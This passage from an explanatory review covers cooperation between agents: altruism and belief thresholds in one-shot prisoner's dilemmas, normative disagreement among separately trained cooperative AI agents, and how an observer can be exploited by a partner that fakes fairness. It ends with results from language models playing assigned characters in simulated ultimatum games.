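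Mistakes in perception do more damage than mistakes in action. When players met only once but could watch each other's dealings with third parties, reciprocators tolerated action error rates of over 20%, but selfish players took over when observers misperceived 7.5% or more of the actions. An accidental defection still leaves everyone with the same evidence, whereas a misperception gives players different beliefs while each assumes that the others saw what it saw, so the common-knowledge shortcut fails.

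The simulations favour the reciprocator in one respect, because its list of possible types included every type in the tournament. Despite its name, the reciprocator stops giving once it is sure that its partner is an unconditional altruist, because b is then close to zero.

### Altruism, belief and confidence

Players who meet only once cannot reward or punish each other later, so cooperation has to come from their preferences and beliefs. Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, analyses this case mathematically. Each player values its own payoff plus α times its partner's, and α, the player's altruism, is private. Let T, R, P and S be the prisoner's dilemma payoffs and q the probability that the player assigns to its partner cooperating. The player should cooperate if its α is at least

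α_cut(q) = [(P − S) + qK] / [(T − P) − qK], where K = (T − R) − (P − S).

The temptation, T − R, is what a player gains by defecting against a cooperator. The fear term, P − S, is what it loses by cooperating with a defector instead of defecting too.

When fear outweighs temptation, K is negative and trust encourages cooperation. With T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −2, the altruism needed to cooperate falls from 1 for a player who expects defection to one third for a player who expects cooperation. A player with α = 0.6 cooperates only if q, the probability they assign to their partner cooperating, is at least one half. If people's altruism is spread evenly between one third and 1, universal cooperation and universal defection are both equilibria for the same people and payoffs. Hashidate suggests that history, framing or communication may determine which one occurs.

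The uncooperative equilibrium in this example lasts only if everyone is certain that nobody will cooperate. If everyone expected 10% of people to cooperate, 14% would do so. If they then expected 14%, 20% would cooperate, and so on towards universal cooperation.

When temptation outweighs fear, trust has the opposite effect and makes a player less willing to cooperate. Suppose T = 10, R = 5, P = 1 and S = 0. A player with α = 0.5 cooperates if it puts its partner's chance of cooperating at 0.57, because the cutoff for α is then 0.49. If it learns that the chance is really 0.9, the cutoff rises to 0.85 and it defects. A player who accepts Bicchieri's norm of cooperation would not switch to defecting, because it prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator.

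Hashidate then considers players who do not fully trust their beliefs, with a parameter θ measuring their confidence. The lower θ is, the more a player guards against error by shifting probability towards less altruistic partners. The player does this by multiplying the probability of each level of altruism by exp(−L/θ), where L increases with altruism. With the temptation payoffs above and altruism spread evenly between 0.11 and 1, 64% of partners are above a benchmark of 0.43, the cutoff for a player who thinks cooperation and defection equally likely. A player with θ = 20 acts as if this share were 57%, and one with θ = 5 as if it were 36%. The perceived share falls below half when θ is less than about 10.28, and Hashidate concludes that cooperation then unravels.

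This conclusion conflicts with the cutoff rule for the same payoffs. Because temptation dominates, a player who expects less cooperation needs less altruism to cooperate. A player with α = 0.45 would defect at q = 0.57 but cooperate if doubt lowered q to 0.3, where the cutoff is 0.28. The conflict arises because Hashidate derives the confidence result from an acknowledged approximation that leaves out the partner's own response.

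The argument is more convincing when fear dominates. With the first set of payoffs, a player with α = 0.6 and a best guess of q = 0.6 would cooperate, but would defect if doubt lowered that estimate to 0.4.

The paper predicts that, of two people who are equally altruistic and hold the same belief about their partner, the more confident one will cooperate more, but it contains no experiment. As Hashidate notes, Gill and Rosokha found in 2024 that beliefs about a partner's cooperation strongly predict behaviour in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. That supports the role of beliefs but does not test the role of confidence.

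### When two fair agents disagree

The prisoner's dilemma has only one obvious way to cooperate. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies bargaining problems, in which several outcomes benefit both players but each player prefers a different one. In its main example, two players choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. If both choose Bach, the first player gets 4 points and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2, and if they choose differently, both get nothing.

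A welfare function ranks outcomes by combining the players' payoffs. The utilitarian function adds the payoffs and ranks Bach above Stravinsky, by 5 to 4. The egalitarian function uses only the worse-off player's payoff and ranks Stravinsky above Bach, by 2 to 1. The Nash function multiplies the payoffs and ranks a coin toss that both players can see above either concert. The toss gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which multiply to 4.5, compared with 4 for each concert. All three functions treat the players impartially, so each is a reasonable idea of fairness.

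Suppose the first player is utilitarian and the second egalitarian. If each follows its own norm, they go to different concerts and get nothing. Estimating each other's norms correctly is not enough, because if each adopts the other's norm, they still go to different concerts. They also need a way to decide whose norm to follow. The prior-selection problem described earlier is similar, except that there the agents disagree about facts.

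Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately and then paired them. One type of agent learned a cooperative policy that maximised a given welfare function, and punished partners who departed from it. In games with a single cooperative outcome, such as the prisoner's dilemma, separately trained agents usually cooperated. In bargaining problems, separately trained agents with the same welfare function did slightly worse than agents trained together, and those with different welfare functions did much worse.

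The trouble arose partly because agents mistook a different norm for defection. In one game, players collected coins on a grid. Some coins could only be collected by both players together, and these benefited one player more than the other. A player could collect the other coins alone. Utilitarian agents followed a norm of collecting only the joint coins. Under the norm of inequality-averse agents, the player who benefited less should sometimes take a coin alone. Utilitarian partners treated this as cheating and punished it.

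On a scale where 1 is the best possible result under either norm, two utilitarian agents scored 0.82 in this game, but a utilitarian agent paired with an inequality-averse one scored only 0.12. When the two agents swapped positions, the score was 0.92, probably because the utilitarian was now the player who benefited less and had no incentive to take coins alone, so its partner had nothing to punish.

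The remedy was to make agents norm-adaptive, meaning they can follow different norms in different circumstances. Each agent starts with one welfare function from a set it finds acceptable. If its partner seems to be following a different one, the agent picks again from its set. It punishes only what it recognises as real defection. When the second agent in the failing pair could adopt either norm, the score rose from 0.12 to 0.69. In the concert game, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no welfare function in common.

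But flexible agents are easy to exploit, because an agent that accepts either norm ends up following the norm of a partner that accepts only one. The table shows the choice this creates for two designers in the concert game, assuming that two adaptive agents settle on each concert half the time. Each cell gives the first player's points, then the second's.

| | Second player adapts | Second player insists on Stravinsky |
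|---|---|---|
| First player adapts | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| First player insists on Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each designer does better with an agent that insists on its own norm if the other agent adapts, and with one that adapts if the other insists. Both designers therefore want to be the first to commit to insisting, but if both commit, their agents get nothing. Even a designer who thinks the other side's norm is reasonable has this incentive.

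Better training cannot remove the conflict entirely. Stastny and colleagues proved that when each agent follows its part of a different equilibrium, neither can get more than the lower of its payoffs under the two norms. In the concert game, this limit is 2 points for the first player and 1 for the second. A policy that exceeds the limit against partners with other norms is no longer part of an equilibrium, so others can exploit it.

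The experiments also made the agents' task easier than it would be in practice. Each agent knew its partner's rewards exactly and chose from a short list of welfare functions. A real partner might misstate what it wants, or claim to be inflexible, to get a better deal.

### Exploiting an agent that trusts its own norm

A partner with no norm of fairness can exploit an observer that is slow to stop believing the partner is fair. Suppose the observer gains 2 points from a joint task if both cooperate, loses 2 if it cooperates alone, and gets 0 if it opts out. It treats its estimate of the partner's fairness rate as the probability that the partner will cooperate, so it cooperates while the estimate is at least 0.5 and opts out permanently once the estimate falls below that. The observer's own fairness rate is 0.8, and the partner is never fair.

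After n rounds, the Bayesian estimate is 0.8κ/(κ + n), where κ is the anchor strength, and it drops below 0.5 once n exceeds 0.6κ. The observer stops after 3 rounds if κ is 4, having lost 6 points, and after 13 rounds if κ is 20, having lost 26. If it instead gives its own norm a fixed weight of 0.7, its estimate never falls below 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so it never stops.

A strong anchor also helps the observer by making it less likely to leave a decent partner after some bad luck. The observer leaves once unfair choices outnumber fair ones by 3 if κ = 4, or by 13 if κ = 20. A partner that is fair 60% of the time is worth cooperating with. The probability that its unfair choices ever lead by 3 is (0.4/0.6)³, or 0.30, compared with only 0.005 for a lead of 13.

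A cleverer partner acts fairly until the observer trusts it and then stops. Its first choices look just like a fair partner's, as with the strategic fairness described earlier. Under the Bayesian rule, each early fair choice adds one round of exploitation. Ten fair choices let the partner exploit the observer for 13 rounds when κ is 4 and 23 rounds when κ is 20.

The observer can limit this by forgetting old evidence. The last row of the table shows the results for an observer that starts with κ = 4 and discounts all its counts by the same factor of 0.9 as before.

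| Rule | Rounds exploited if the partner is never fair | Rounds exploited after ten fair choices | Chance of eventually leaving a partner who is fair 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, κ = 4 | 3 | 13 | 0.30 |
| Bayesian, κ = 20 | 13 | 23 | 0.005 |
| Fixed weight of 0.7 on self | No limit | No limit | 0 |
| κ = 4 with forgetting | 3 | 6 | 1 |

With forgetting, a partner can never exploit the observer for more than 7 rounds in a row, however long it behaved well before. But the observer will eventually leave any partner that is sometimes unfair, because a long enough run of unfair choices is bound to occur.

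Alternatively, the observer can include opportunists among the types it considers. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.9 that its partner is fair-minded and makes fair choices nine times in ten, and 0.1 that its partner is an opportunist who is always fair for ten rounds and never afterwards. Ten fair choices raise the probability of an opportunist to 0.24, because a fair-minded partner would probably have been unfair at least once by then. An unfair choice in round 11 raises it to 0.76. The chance of a fair choice in the next round is then 0.21, so the observer leaves after being exploited once. It would also leave a fair-minded partner who happened to be unfair in that round, which occurs one time in ten. This defence depends on guessing when an opportunist would switch.

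Changing stakes are a greater danger than a long run of small losses. If every round is worth the same, the observer gains 2 points from each early fair round, which offsets the extra round of exploitation that it leads to. With κ = 4, the observer's net loss is 6 points however long the partner pretends to be fair. But if the partner is fair in ten small tasks and then defects in one worth 50 times as much, the observer gains 20 points and loses 100. An observer that only counts fair choices would not anticipate this. A simple protection is never to risk more on a partner than the observer has already gained from that partner, apart from a small initial stake.

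Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues point out that a partner who merely looks cooperative would affect only the Bayesian Reciprocator's starting belief, so a few defections would expose the partner. A partner who has earned trust through its conduct is harder to catch, because the agent becomes more forgiving as it grows more certain. In the earlier example, a partner who had raised b to 0.95 could defect once and still receive help.

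### Theory-of-mind prompts in the ultimatum game

Designers can also ask a language model to reason about its partner before it acts. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (Yadav, Lan and colleagues, 2025) tested such prompts in 2,700 simulated ultimatum games between language models. A proposer and a responder had up to five rounds to agree on how to split $10, and both got nothing if they failed. The researchers told each model to be greedy, fair or selfless, and ran ten games for every combination of six models, nine pairings of these characters and five prompts.

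The researchers asked the model for no reasoning in one prompt and for step-by-step thinking in another. In the other three, they asked it to consider its own beliefs, desires and intentions, those of the other player, or both. They then measured how far each agent's behaviour deviated from a target for its role and character. For example, a fair proposer should keep 50% and a greedy one at least 70%.

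The table shows how each prompt changed this deviation compared with step-by-step reasoning. A lower deviation is better for proposals and acceptances, but a higher one is better for rejections because it means the agent rejected an offer further from its norm. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

| Prompt | Proposing | Accepting | Rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | −0.14* | +0.26* | −0.39* |
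| Own mental states | −0.12* | −0.17 | +0.05 |
| Other player's mental states | −0.16* | −0.03 | −0.14 |
| Both | −0.14* | −0.25* | −0.21* |

Proposers came closest to their targets when they considered the other player's mental states, which makes sense because they have to anticipate the response. But proposers who did no reasoning came almost as close, so most of the improvement came from dropping step-by-step reasoning. Responders accepted offers most appropriately when they considered both players' mental states. No theory-of-mind prompt significantly improved their rejections.

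Even these differences are uncertain. When Yadav and colleagues reanalysed the data to allow for similarities between related games, most of the effects of the prompts disappeared, while the effects of the assigned characters largely remained. The targets are also rules of thumb drawn from earlier studies of people, not from people playing this version of the game. A smaller deviation doesn't always mean more cooperation either, since a greedy agent meets its target by demanding more.

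The assigned characters mattered more than the prompts. Two fair agents reached a deal in every game. Greedy proposers nearly always chose a greedy strategy but got 60–64% of the money on average, below their 70% target. Yadav and colleagues suspect that training models to be cooperative makes it hard for them to act out extreme characters, but they did not test models without that training.

A smaller check on newer models also found that those playing greedy characters often kept less than they could have. Claude Opus 4.8, told to be greedy, split the money equally with fair and greedy responders but kept 89–90% when the responder was selfless. The check ran ten games per condition and compared only two prompts, one with no reasoning and one with reasoning about both players' mental states, so it cannot show whether newer proposers benefit from reasoning only about the other player's mental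 state.
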